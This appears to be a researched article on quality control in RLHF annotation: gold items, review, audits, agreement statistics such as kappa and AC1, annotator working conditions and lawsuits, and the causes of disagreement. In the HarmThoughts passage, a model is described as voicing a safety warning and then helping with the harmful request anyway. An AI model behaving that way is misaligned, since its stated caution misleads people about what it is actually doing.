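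New annotators study the guideline and label practice tasks, then compare their labels with the expected ones until they apply the rules roughly the same way. Mercor, a company that supplies expert annotators, advises customers to try a couple of tasks themselves first. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* warns that the first few tasks often reveal inconsistencies nobody had noticed.

The sample style guide in Mercor's template gives a good and a bad example of clear language, but the two answers are identical, so an annotator would have to ask what is wrong with the bad one.

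In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US trade union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, 87 per cent of 160 surveyed data workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those given estimated completion times felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns for these workers, and its interviewees include a rater of Google's search results, so the figures may not match conditions in RLHF projects.

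Training annotators for safety work takes longer to do well because they have to learn a company's policy as well as how to recognise harm, and the policy may contradict their own judgement. This makes time pressure a particular problem. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) describes a complaint alleging that Scale AI gave workers too little time to draft responses to questions about self-harm and violence.

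### Gold items

The developer mixes gold items, which are tasks with known answers, in with ordinary tasks. If an annotator gets too many of these wrong, a reviewer can look at the rest of that person's work.

A check with only a few gold items can't reliably screen out annotators who guess. If each item is a choice between two responses and the pass mark is 80 per cent, an annotator who guesses has a 19 per cent chance of passing with five items, but only a 0.6 per cent chance with 20.

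Gold items work best where one answer is clearly correct, such as a sum or a date. They work less well for tone, and using only easy items doesn't test how annotators handle hard cases. In safety data, the hard cases are often the borderline prompts that matter most, and the correct answer depends on policy, which can change suddenly. After Meta removed its rules allowing romantic roleplay with children in 2025, annotators who followed the new policy would have been marked wrong on any gold item still based on the old rules.

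### Repeated labelling

Several annotators can label the same task without seeing one another's answers. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90 per cent of the time. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA added annotators only to responses whose first scores differed widely, so the extra money was spent on the difficult cases.

Repetition doesn't remove shared biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and agreement makes the resulting labels look reliable.

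On safety tasks, a majority can also outvote the only person who noticed the harm. For example, if two of three annotators don't recognise a coded slur, the majority label will be "safe" even if the third does. A developer can avoid this by sending every response with at least one "unsafe" vote to a reviewer. The drawback of repeated labelling is that it exposes more people to the same material.

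### Review by a second annotator

Reviewing a label takes less work than labelling the task again, but reviewers may defer to the first annotator, as PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators may have deferred to GPT-4.

Mercor recommends a detailed grading rubric, which annotators can also use to review each other. In its example, the reviewer looks for major and minor errors in accuracy, relevance, completeness, language and style. A simple rule might be to reject any task with a major error. Reviewers can instead tag the exact words that are wrong, which gives the annotator more useful feedback but requires better software.

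The same rubric wouldn't work for red-teaming because it requires both the prompt and the response to be free of inappropriate content. A reviewer who applied it strictly would reject almost every adversarial prompt. Safety reviewers instead need to check whether the prompt tests the intended harm and whether the annotator judged the response under the right rule.

### Adjudication

An adjudicator settles labels that remain in dispute. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that combines adjudication with several earlier checks. Its dataset is a safety benchmark, not RLHF training data. It contains 1,018 reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models write before an answer, each at least partly harmful.

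Each sentence gets one of 16 labels according to its role in the reasoning. For example, a warning that something is illegal counts as "risk acknowledgement" if a refusal follows, but as "performative safety" if the model goes on to help anyway.

Twelve candidates took a screening test on easily confused labels, and the researchers selected eight who scored above 60 per cent. The researchers say that some of the labels can only be told apart in context, but the test used isolated sentences, so it probably did not measure part of the skill that annotators needed.

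The eight annotators worked in two groups of four. One group labelled 359 sentences and the other 332, and each annotator worked independently. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. All the annotators then reviewed the disagreements with the researchers. They refined the definitions, wrote rules for telling similar labels apart, and decided the final labels by majority vote.

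This discussion improved both the guideline and the individual labels. But the 691 sentences came from 13 traces, and Kakkar and colleagues give the same numbers for the material they used to develop the 16 categories. If it was the same material, the agreement may be higher than it would be on new traces. Another round of independent labelling on unseen traces would test the revised rules better.

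The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label all 56,931 sentences, using the human labels as examples. People had reviewed only about 1.2 per cent of the dataset. In one check, the model used the 16 labels in similar proportions to the annotators, but it could have done so while mislabelling many sentences.

When annotators dispute a capability label, an adjudicator can often look up the fact, run the code or ask a specialist. Safety disputes may depend on what the developer wants to allow, which expertise cannot settle. The adjudicator then needs authority to interpret the policy, or access to someone who has it. Project Lily's contractors, for instance, had to escalate potential safety concerns.

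### Audit by the developer

Before accepting a batch, the developer can check a sample of it, as the Safe RLHF researchers did with their 90 per cent threshold.

Chance has a large effect on the result when researchers check only a sample of labels. If they would agree with 88 per cent of the labels in a batch of 1,000, a random sample of 100 would still reach 90 per cent agreement about one time in three.

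Rare but serious errors are a bigger problem for safety data than for capability data. If five labels in a batch of 1,000 wrongly mark a dangerous answer as safe, a random sample of 100 will miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. Even if the sample includes one, the batch can easily pass, because one error in 100 is far below the limit for rejection. An overall approval rate is a reasonable test for capability data, where most single errors do little damage. For safety data, the developer should also check every label in a small group where mistakes would be worst, such as answers marked safe in the most severe harm categories.

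### Revising the guideline

If annotators keep asking the same question, the guideline is probably unclear. Mercor suggests recording each question and its outcome in a shared spreadsheet, then adding common ones to an FAQ. It warns against leaving the answers in a Slack channel, where new annotators will struggle to find them.

Mercor also recommends numbering each version of the guideline and recording which version applied to each task. Suppose version 1.1 forbids listing swear words and version 1.2 allows it for language learners. Without the version number, a reviewer could penalise an annotator for following the rule in force at the time, and the developer could train on labels based on the old rule.

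A model trained on old capability labels may only learn an outdated preference about length or style, but one trained on old safety labels can learn to do something the developer now forbids. A policy change may therefore mean relabelling or discarding earlier work.

| Stage | Capability data | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Qualifications and sample tasks | Tests on sensitive material, after a warning |
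| Training and calibration | Practice with facts, quality and style | Practice with the company's policy and harm categories |
| Gold items | Best for questions with clear answers | Need updating whenever the policy changes |
| Repeated labelling | A majority usually works | One "unsafe" vote may justify a review, and each extra label adds exposure |
| Second annotator | Checks accuracy, completeness and style | Checks the intended harm and the rule applied |
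| Adjudication | A source, test or specialist can often decide | Somebody with authority over the policy may have to decide |
| Audit | A random sample gives a fair picture | Also needs a full check of the most dangerous categories |
| Revision | Old labels may teach an outdated style | Old labels may teach forbidden behaviour |

### Annotators who use AI or cheat

Some annotators ask a chatbot to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. All three said the rules forbid reviewers from using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

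According to the documents, reviewers should look for AI-written work but must not use GPTZero or any other detection tool, because such tools are unreliable. They can't use Grammarly or AI translation either. They look for signs such as repetitive words, too many em dashes and very fast work, and should judge the overall pattern rather than rely on one sign. They must not explain their suspicions to the annotator, who could use the explanation to hide AI use better.

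Each of these signs has innocent explanations. An experienced annotator may work quickly, and guidelines sometimes cause the repetition, as when NVIDIA's rules for HelpSteer3 set the opening words of every justification. Keeping the reasons secret makes evasion harder, but it also makes it difficult for an innocent person to answer the accusation. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes, though this doesn't show how often that answer is right.

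Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Gold items are unlikely to catch annotators who have a chatbot do their work, since a good chatbot can answer easy ones correctly. Reviewers have a better chance with demonstrations and written justifications, especially if they read many by the same person. A preference comparison without a written justification leaves no text to examine, so a reviewer could ask the annotator to explain a few choices in a live conversation or repeat some tasks under supervision.

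Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies. This person sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one to sabotage training. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

Whether a bad choice reaches the training data depends on how many people label each task. If only one person does, the choice goes straight into the data. When three annotators label each task and each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If one of them guesses instead, the majority's accuracy falls to 80 per cent. If one always picks the worse answer, it falls to 64 per cent, which is less than either of the other two would achieve alone.

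Gold items can detect both guessing and sabotage, and distinguish between them. On choices between two responses, someone who guesses will get about half right, while a consistent saboteur will get almost none. Repeated labelling would also show that the saboteur nearly always disagrees with everyone else. A saboteur who recognises the gold items can answer those honestly, so developers need to make them look like ordinary tasks. Requiring a written reason for each choice would also help, because a reviewer may notice a reason that is weak or doesn't fit the responses.

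### Exposure and the right to stop

Reviewers and auditors see the same disturbing material as the safety annotators whose work they check. *Tasked with Troubling Content*, advice to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, recommends telling workers what kinds of data to expect and letting them opt out of disturbing material. It also recommends tailored training, mental health support for both prevention and treatment, and a procedure for investigating complaints. The firm wrote this in response to a lawsuit and presents no evidence on how well each measure works.

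An opt-out helps only if workers can afford to use it. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, the median wage was $15 an hour, and 66 per cent of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks. Only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. These workers may accept disturbing tasks because they would otherwise have none. Anthropic handled this better in 2022 by inviting red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task.

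Counselling may also be hard to get, since only 23 per cent of the union's respondents had health insurance from their employer. Conditions vary between projects. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT annotators anonymously, and the 19 who replied generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair.

Opt-outs could also affect the labels, because if the people most hurt by a type of abuse stop reviewing it, the team may lose those who recognise it best. This is a reason to recruit more widely rather than make anyone continue.

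Policy staff should approve the harm categories and the kinds of prompts before annotators start. This can spare annotators exposure to material the developer will never use. It also makes the developer responsible for deciding what people have to read, so freelancers don't have to guess how extreme a prompt should be.

Contractors for Scale AI say that safeguards like these were missing. Six who had worked on its Outlier platform filed a proposed class action, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, on 17 January 2025, according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's summary of the complaint, the work covered suicidal thoughts, child sexual assault and violence, and sometimes involved hours of distressing conversation with a model. The contractors say that they developed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and that Scale gave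 them too little warning and support. The firm's undated article describes the case as still pending in federal court in California.

Scale disputed the claims, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers.

### Pay and monitoring

The $12.5 million settlement is in another case, *McKinney v. Scale AI*, which began in December 2024 with the complaint about too little time for safety responses. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, alleged that Scale wrongly treated its workers as independent contractors, took periodic screenshots of their computers and docked their pay when tasks took longer than estimated. A California court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Scale denies liability.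 The parties settled before trial, so the case did not determine whether these workers were legally employees.

Gazetteer SF reported that a former Scale employee, Chloe Agape, sued over wages on 9 May 2025, the same day the US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of the company. A retaliation charge filed on 11 August 2026 remains open, according to the US National Labor Relations Board's case page, *Scale AI* (2026). A charge is an allegation, not a finding by the board.

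Mercor faces lawsuits too. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reported at least seven class actions in April 2026. The plaintiffs say a data breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots. They also say Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

Monitoring can help a vendor catch workers who paste answers from a chatbot, but it can also record a lot about honest workers. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *Une association de défense de la vie privée porte plainte*, Marchandon describes allegations that Outlier used up to 19 trackers and logged keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group, found that the resulting file could be turned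 into a video of a whole work session.

The group's Thomas Le Bonniec, citing interviews with workers, also said that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which works out to one task about every seven minutes without a break. If a platform pays people to hurry, very fast work is much weaker evidence that they are using AI.

Scale called the complaints unfounded and said it had disclosed its practices to workers and required their consent, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It said some projects use a tool that records time and screen activity, and that contributors opt into the tool and switch it on themselves. But a freelancer who refuses presumably can't work on those projects, so opting in may be less voluntary than it sounds.

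## How is agreement measured, and how high is it?

Screening tests, repeated labelling and audits all compare one person's labels with another's. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two annotators labelled the same way. As with OpenAI's screening test, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label is.

Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the agreement that guessing at the same label rates would produce. Most versions use the same formula:

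(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the annotators agreed only as much as expected by chance, and a negative score means they agreed less than that. Versions of the score differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement.

### How the same raw agreement gives different scores

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who labelled the same items. It estimates the agreement expected by chance from how often each annotator used each label. If both mark half the items unsafe, labelling independently at random at that rate would make them agree on "unsafe" for a quarter of the items and on "safe" for another quarter, so expected agreement is 0.50.

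Suppose Asha and Tom label two batches of 100 responses and agree on 92 in each. Safe and unsafe responses are equally common in the first batch, but unsafe ones are rare in the second.

| | Balanced batch | Batch with few unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 46 | 90 |
| Both say unsafe | 46 | 2 |
| Only Asha says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only Tom says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
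| Expected agreement under kappa | 0.50 | 0.887 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the second batch, each annotator marks 94 responses safe and 6 unsafe. Expected agreement is therefore 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. Asha and Tom's actual agreement is only 0.033 higher, out of a possible 0.113, which gives a kappa of 0.29.

The low figure reflects a real problem. Tom agreed with Asha on only two of the six responses she marked unsafe. A developer looking for unsafe responses needs to know this, and the raw agreement of 92 per cent doesn't show it.

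The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to stay stable when one label dominates. With two labels, it estimates expected agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the annotators marked unsafe. In the second batch, expected agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.113, so AC1 is 0.91.

AC1 can be misleadingly high, though. If Asha and Tom had agreed on 92 safe responses and no unsafe ones, AC1 would still be 0.91, while kappa would fall slightly below zero. When unsafe labels are rare, it is best to publish the four counts so that readers can calculate either statistic. Two datasets' kappas may differ only because one dataset had more harmful items, and readers can't check this without the counts.

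### Which statistic suits which task?

Weighted kappa suits ratings on an ordered scale because it penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance between two scores. On HelpSteer2's scale of 0 to 4, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 3 and 4.

It works less well for preferences. HelpSteer3's scores run from −3 to +3, with the sign showing which response the annotator favours. If the penalty uses these numbers, it is the same for two annotators who choose −1 and +1 as for two who choose +1 and +3, even though only the first pair disagree about which response is better.

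Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of annotators per item, who needn't be the same people each time. Krippendorff's alpha also works when items have different numbers of labels, and it lets researchers define how far apart two labels are.

That flexibility helps when a label is a set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, had three of their team label the reasons for disagreements in existing preference data, with several reasons allowed per disagreement. On one dataset, Cohen's kappa was 0.59 when only identical sets counted as agreement, and alpha was 0.68 with partial credit for overlapping sets. The harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF would need similar treatment, because annotators can apply several to one answer.

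| Task | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two annotators, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa |
| Two annotators, scores on an ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Three annotators from a larger pool, safe or unsafe | Fleiss' kappa |
| Uneven numbers of annotators, or several categories per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Any task where one label is rare | Kappa and AC1 together, with the counts |
| A choice between two responses in random order | Raw agreement, since guessing gives about 50 per cent |

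Researchers don't always choose this way. Wang and colleagues used weighted Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2 because its roughly 1,000 annotators rarely labelled the same items. That is an odd reason to reject Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, since neither requires the same people to label every item, and alpha can also weight ordered scores.

### Agreement before filtering

Most published agreement figures for capability data are for ratings and preferences. Zhang and colleagues calculated agreement for HelpSteer2, with every label included, and for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 response pairs, each compared by four annotators.

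For safety data, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement on safety labels and on both kinds of preference. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set for evaluating safety filters, with three kinds of label. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) describes AIMS, a dataset of difficult prompts from WildGuard's training data. Neither WildGuard nor AIMS contains preference comparisons for RLHF, but their annotators made similar kinds of judgement about harm.

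The figures below come from labels that the researchers had not filtered for agreement, as far as their papers report. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1.

| Dataset | Judgement and scale | Items | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Preference, from rankings | Mostly customers' prompts | Training team of about 40 | Raw, 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Preference, from rankings | Mostly customers' prompts | Separate, unscreened group | Raw, 77.3% |
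| Anthropic, 2022 | Preference between two responses | Conversations with a model | Researchers against annotators | Raw, about 63% |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Preference between models, 7 points | About 4,000 evaluation prompts | 3 per pair | AC2, 0.37–0.55 |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Helpfulness, 0–4 | Mostly ChatGPT users' prompts | At least 3 per response | Weighted kappa, 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, 2025 re-analysis | Preference inferred from helpfulness scores | About 12,000 pairs | 3–5 per pair | Weighted kappa, 0.389 |
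| MultiPref, 2025 analysis | Preference, 5 options including a tie | About 10,000 pairs | 4 per pair | Weighted kappa, 0.268 |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Helpfulness preference | Red-team prompts | Team of over 70 | Raw, 62.39% |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Harmlessness preference | Red-team prompts | Team of over 70 | Raw, 60.91% |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | Question and answer, safe or unsafe | Red-team prompts | 3.34 per item on average | Raw, 81.68% |
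| Llama 2, 2023 | Safety of one response, 5 points | About 2,000 adversarial prompts | 3 per response | AC2, 0.70–0.95 |
| WildGuard, 2024 | Is the prompt harmful? | 1,725 plain and adversarial items | 3 per item | Fleiss' kappa, 0.55 |
| WildGuard, 2024 | Is the response harmful? | The same items | 3 per item | Fleiss' kappa, 0.50 |
| WildGuard, 2024 | Does the response refuse? | The same items | 3 per item | Fleiss' kappa, 0.72 |
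| AIMS, 2026 | Prompt harm, 4 points reduced to 2 | 225 deliberately hard prompts | 2 or more per prompt, from a team of 6 | Cohen's kappa, 0.55 |

High agreement doesn't show that annotators are good at the job. Annotators in OpenAI's second group had not taken the screening test, yet they agreed with one another more often than the training annotators did. Ouyang and colleagues give margins of about 1.5 points for both agreement rates, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

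Anthropic's figure of about 63 per cent measures agreement between researchers and annotators, rather than between annotators. Two annotators could agree with each other far more often and still differ from the researchers. Close agreement with the researchers would have been surprising, given such short instructions.

HelpSteer2's two figures also measure different things. The 0.465 measures agreement on the scores of individual responses. For the re-analysis, Zhang and colleagues subtracted one response's score from the other's and treated the difference as a preference. The difference includes the errors in both scores, so agreement on it should be lower.

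To choose the AIMS prompts, Ferrao and colleagues had three classifiers estimate the probability that each prompt was harmful, then kept those with a mean estimate between 0.35 and 0.65. The kappa of 0.55 is surprisingly high for prompts selected this way, and is the same as for prompt harm in WildGuard's broader test set.

The AIMS annotators may have agreed more because they first practised on a shared set of 30 prompts and could remove any prompt that was too ambiguous to judge. The selected prompts may have been more evenly divided between safe and harmful, which tends to raise kappa. The two projects also used different versions of kappa.

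Ferrao and colleagues point out that most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the four-point scale. But two of those neighbours are "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", and annotators who split between them disagreed about whether the prompt was harmful. If about half the labels were harmful, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that annotators gave opposite verdicts in roughly 22 per cent of comparisons.

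### Agreement after filtering

NVIDIA's published figures rise sharply once its researchers and vendors remove disputed labels.

| Dataset | Judgement | Filtering | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness score | Clearer rules, further review, unreliable annotators removed, three closest labels kept | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2, final | Helpfulness score | The same, and responses with gaps of more than two points removed | 0.791 |
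| HelpSteer2-Preference | Preference | Outlying labels and highly disputed pairs removed | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Preference | Three closest labels kept, highly disputed pairs removed | 0.890 |

Some of the rise in kappa from HelpSteer2's initial 0.465 to 0.706 probably reflects better annotation, because NVIDIA clarified the rules and at least two people reviewed each annotation. But keeping only the labels that agree best also raises kappa, even if the annotation doesn't improve. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest labels would produce perfect agreement.

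HelpSteer2 is much less extreme, because responses had only 3.41 annotators on average. But the extra annotators went to the most disputed responses, where selection could hide the most disagreement. NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all annotations.

Filtering can be sensible if the aim is to train on clear examples. The final kappa then measures only how consistent the remaining labels are. The initial kappa of 0.465 is a better guide to how often two new annotators would agree on the next batch.

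Kappa can also differ between attributes because some attributes' scores vary more widely than others. In the final HelpSteer2 data, kappa was 0.791 for helpfulness but only 0.428 for coherence. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so annotators would often have given similar scores by chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that annotators differed about as much on coherence as on helpfulness.

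Wang and colleagues report a smaller gap in HelpSteer3, with a kappa of 0.857 for multilingual prompts and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the other groups. The same effect may explain this gap, because the multilingual annotators' more cautious judgements varied less between pairs. These annotators may have been as consistent with one another as the others were.

GPT-4's suggested labels may also have raised agreement in PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues report that annotators, inspectors, managers and researchers agreed with one another on 83.8 to 88.2 per cent of labels, slightly above the 81.68 per cent for BeaverTails.

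### Are safety labels more consistent than capability labels?

Llama 2 seems to offer the best evidence that they are, because Meta used AC2 for both. The values were 0.70 to 0.95 for safety and 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness. But annotators compared two responses for helpfulness and rated a single response for safety, and most of the rated responses were safe. As Asha and Tom's second batch shows, AC1 can stay high when unsafe labels are rare, and AC2 behaves similarly. Meta's results fit this explanation, since agreement was lower for models that gave unsafe responses more often.

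BeaverTails allows a fairer comparison, because its annotators compared the same responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement was 62.39 per cent for helpfulness and 60.91 per cent for harmlessness. Safe RLHF's figures for its separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgements were also within 3 points of each other.

BeaverTails annotators saw whether each response had already been labeled safe or unsafe, and they had to rank safe responses above unsafe ones. This rule should have made it easier to agree on harmlessness. Unless annotators thought a label was wrong, they could disagree only about pairs with the same label, which must have been hard to rank.

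In BeaverTails, the form of the question affected agreement much more than its subject. Annotators agreed on 81.68 per cent of safe-or-unsafe labels, over 20 points more than when they judged which response was less harmful. Chance doesn't explain the gap. About 55 per cent of the labels were unsafe, so random labelling at that rate would produce about 51 per cent agreement, close to the 50 per cent assumed for preferences. Corrected for chance, agreement is roughly 0.63 for the safety labels, 0.25 for helpfulness preferences and 0.22 for harmlessness preferences.

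Agreement also varies within safety data. WildGuard annotators agreed more on whether a response was a refusal (kappa 0.72) than on whether it was harmful (kappa 0.50). Annotators can usually see a refusal in the text, but to judge harm they also have to consider what the response might lead to.

Labels with the same name can have different meanings in different datasets. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared a policy-based safety judge with existing datasets and found that most of the judge's conflicts with BeaverTails came from different definitions of harm. In BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, a label applies to the question and answer together, while in many other datasets a dangerous question is harmful in itself. Agreement figures for these datasets therefore measure how consistently people applied each dataset's own rules.

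The published figures don't show whether safety labels are generally more or less consistent than capability labels. In a better test, the same annotators would judge the same responses for both safety and capability, using the same scale and a realistic mix of prompts. The researchers would release all the labels, including those they filtered out.

Many datasets can't contribute to such a test because they have only one label per item. One example is BeaverTails' smaller release, which has about 30,000 question-and-answer pairs. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 of its labels could change if different people relabelled it. It based this on pairs of language models, which disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of BeaverTails samples. The paper predicts that people will disagree more than models do, but in BeaverTails' larger release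 two annotators disagreed about 18 per cent of the time, which is within the models' range.

### How disagreement limits a reward model's accuracy

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it gives the higher score to the response an annotator chose. If annotators disagree, no model can score 100 per cent, because even a model that always predicts the majority's choice is marked wrong whenever the recorded label comes from someone in the minority.

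The highest possible score depends on how the disagreement is distributed. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, which could happen in two very different ways:

- On every pair, about 84 per cent of annotators prefer the same response. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 0.73. A perfect predictor of the majority would match 84 per cent of labels.
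- On 45 per cent of pairs everyone agrees, and on the rest opinion is evenly divided. Two annotators again agree about 73 per cent of the time, but the perfect predictor would match only about 73 per cent of labels, because it could do no better than guess on the divided pairs.

If there are no ties, every other pattern gives a limit between these two. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched 72.4 per cent of preferences from the annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6 per cent from annotators left out of training. The agreement rate alone can't show whether the first figure is close to the limit or more than 11 points below it.

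If 84 per cent of annotators favour the same response on every test pair, labelling each pair by the majority vote of three annotators raises the share of labels a perfect predictor would match from about 73 per cent to about 93 per cent. If the disagreement instead comes from pairs on which opinion is evenly divided, the majority vote on those pairs is still a coin toss, and the limit stays at about 73 per cent.

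Removing divided pairs from the test would raise the score in the second case to 100 per cent without improving the model. Accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if the tests were filtered in the same way. Accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Llama 2's safety reward model, for example, was right on about 94 per cent of safety pairs where annotators considered one response significantly better, but on only about 55 per cent where they saw a negligible difference.

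## Is disagreement a mistake or a difference of view?

Whether a developer should discard a disputed label depends on why the annotators disagreed. Suppose two annotators give opposite safety labels to an answer that explains how to open a locked door. One of them may have hit the wrong button. The guideline may allow general information without saying how much detail counts as general. The user's message may leave it unclear whose door it is. Or both annotators may have understood the rule and the request the same way but disagree about how much risk of burglary to accept in order to help people who have lost their keys.

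| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The annotator fails gold items or labels the same item differently on another day | Retrain or replace the annotator, then relabel |
| Unclear guideline | Annotators split in the same way on every case of one kind | Rewrite the rule, add an example, then relabel those cases |
| Ambiguous prompt | Annotators describe the user's request differently | Add context, skip the prompt, or favour answers that ask what the user meant |
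| Different values | Annotators read the rule and the request alike, and stand by their labels | Let somebody with authority decide, or record both views |

The wrong remedy for disagreement can do damage. A clearer guideline won't help an annotator who isn't reading it, and retraining an annotator who holds a different view may just teach them to hide it. The causes of disagreement also overlap. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* explains that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between people's values. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a response may quote a slur for educational purposes, and whoever decides will side with some annotators against others.

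### Disputes about length, format and unclear requests

For capability data, Zhang and colleagues studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with all disputed labels still included. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2's were divided.

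The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten categories. Disagreement over one pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| What the annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
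| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| An ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Declining for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Declining because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Either could be what the user wanted. MultiPref includes some of Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, which probably explains why its annotators disagreed more about refusals. They often disagreed even when both responses refused, so a guideline that covers only when to refuse doesn't address many of their disagreements.

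Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The shares support this only roughly, because they come from small samples, with 100 pairs from each dataset used to develop the categories and 50 more to test them. The researchers also had to infer the causes from the responses, so they might have counted a careless choice between a long answer and a short one as a disagreement about length. In the error category, at least some annotators had probably missed a mistake.

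Some disagreements over taste also reflect gaps in the guideline. Annotators relied on their own preferences about length until HelpSteer3 added a rule that length should normally only break ties. The rule may have made labels more consistent, but users will still differ over how much detail they want.

### What reward models learn from split votes

In theory, a Bradley-Terry reward model should learn to give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One of them, trained on HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart on pairs with a clear winner and 1.34 points apart on pairs where each response had strong supporters.

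Training a Bradley-Terry model on every annotator's vote in MultiPref, instead of the majority's choice, lowered its average confidence on clear pairs from 79 to 67 per cent, but it still couldn't tell clear pairs from divided ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.44 at this, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on majority labels. A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can't distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two that divide annotators evenly.

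The researchers therefore trained reward models to predict both an average score and a spread for each response. Suppose response A scores half a point higher than response B on average, and differences of less than half a point count as ties. If the spread of the difference (its standard deviation) is 0.5, the model predicts that 50 per cent of annotators will prefer A, 48 per cent will see a tie and 2 per cent will prefer B. If the spread is 1.5, 50 per cent will still prefer A, but 25 per cent will prefer B.

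On MultiPref, this model and the ordinary one both picked the preferred response about 66 per cent of the time, and this model scored 0.62 at finding pairs that annotators disagreed on. The best score on HelpSteer2 was 0.65, from a model that predicted how annotators' ratings would be distributed across the scale. These scores are too low for a developer to discard pairs automatically, but the models could help the developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators.

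### DICES and the views of different groups

With three to five labels per item, a developer can't tell whether a lone dissenter is unusual or represents a large minority. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels per item in *DICES Dataset*, which covers conversations where people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the main set, 123 annotators in the United States each labelled all 350 conversations for harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. The researchers then removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 labels from annotators in India and the United States.

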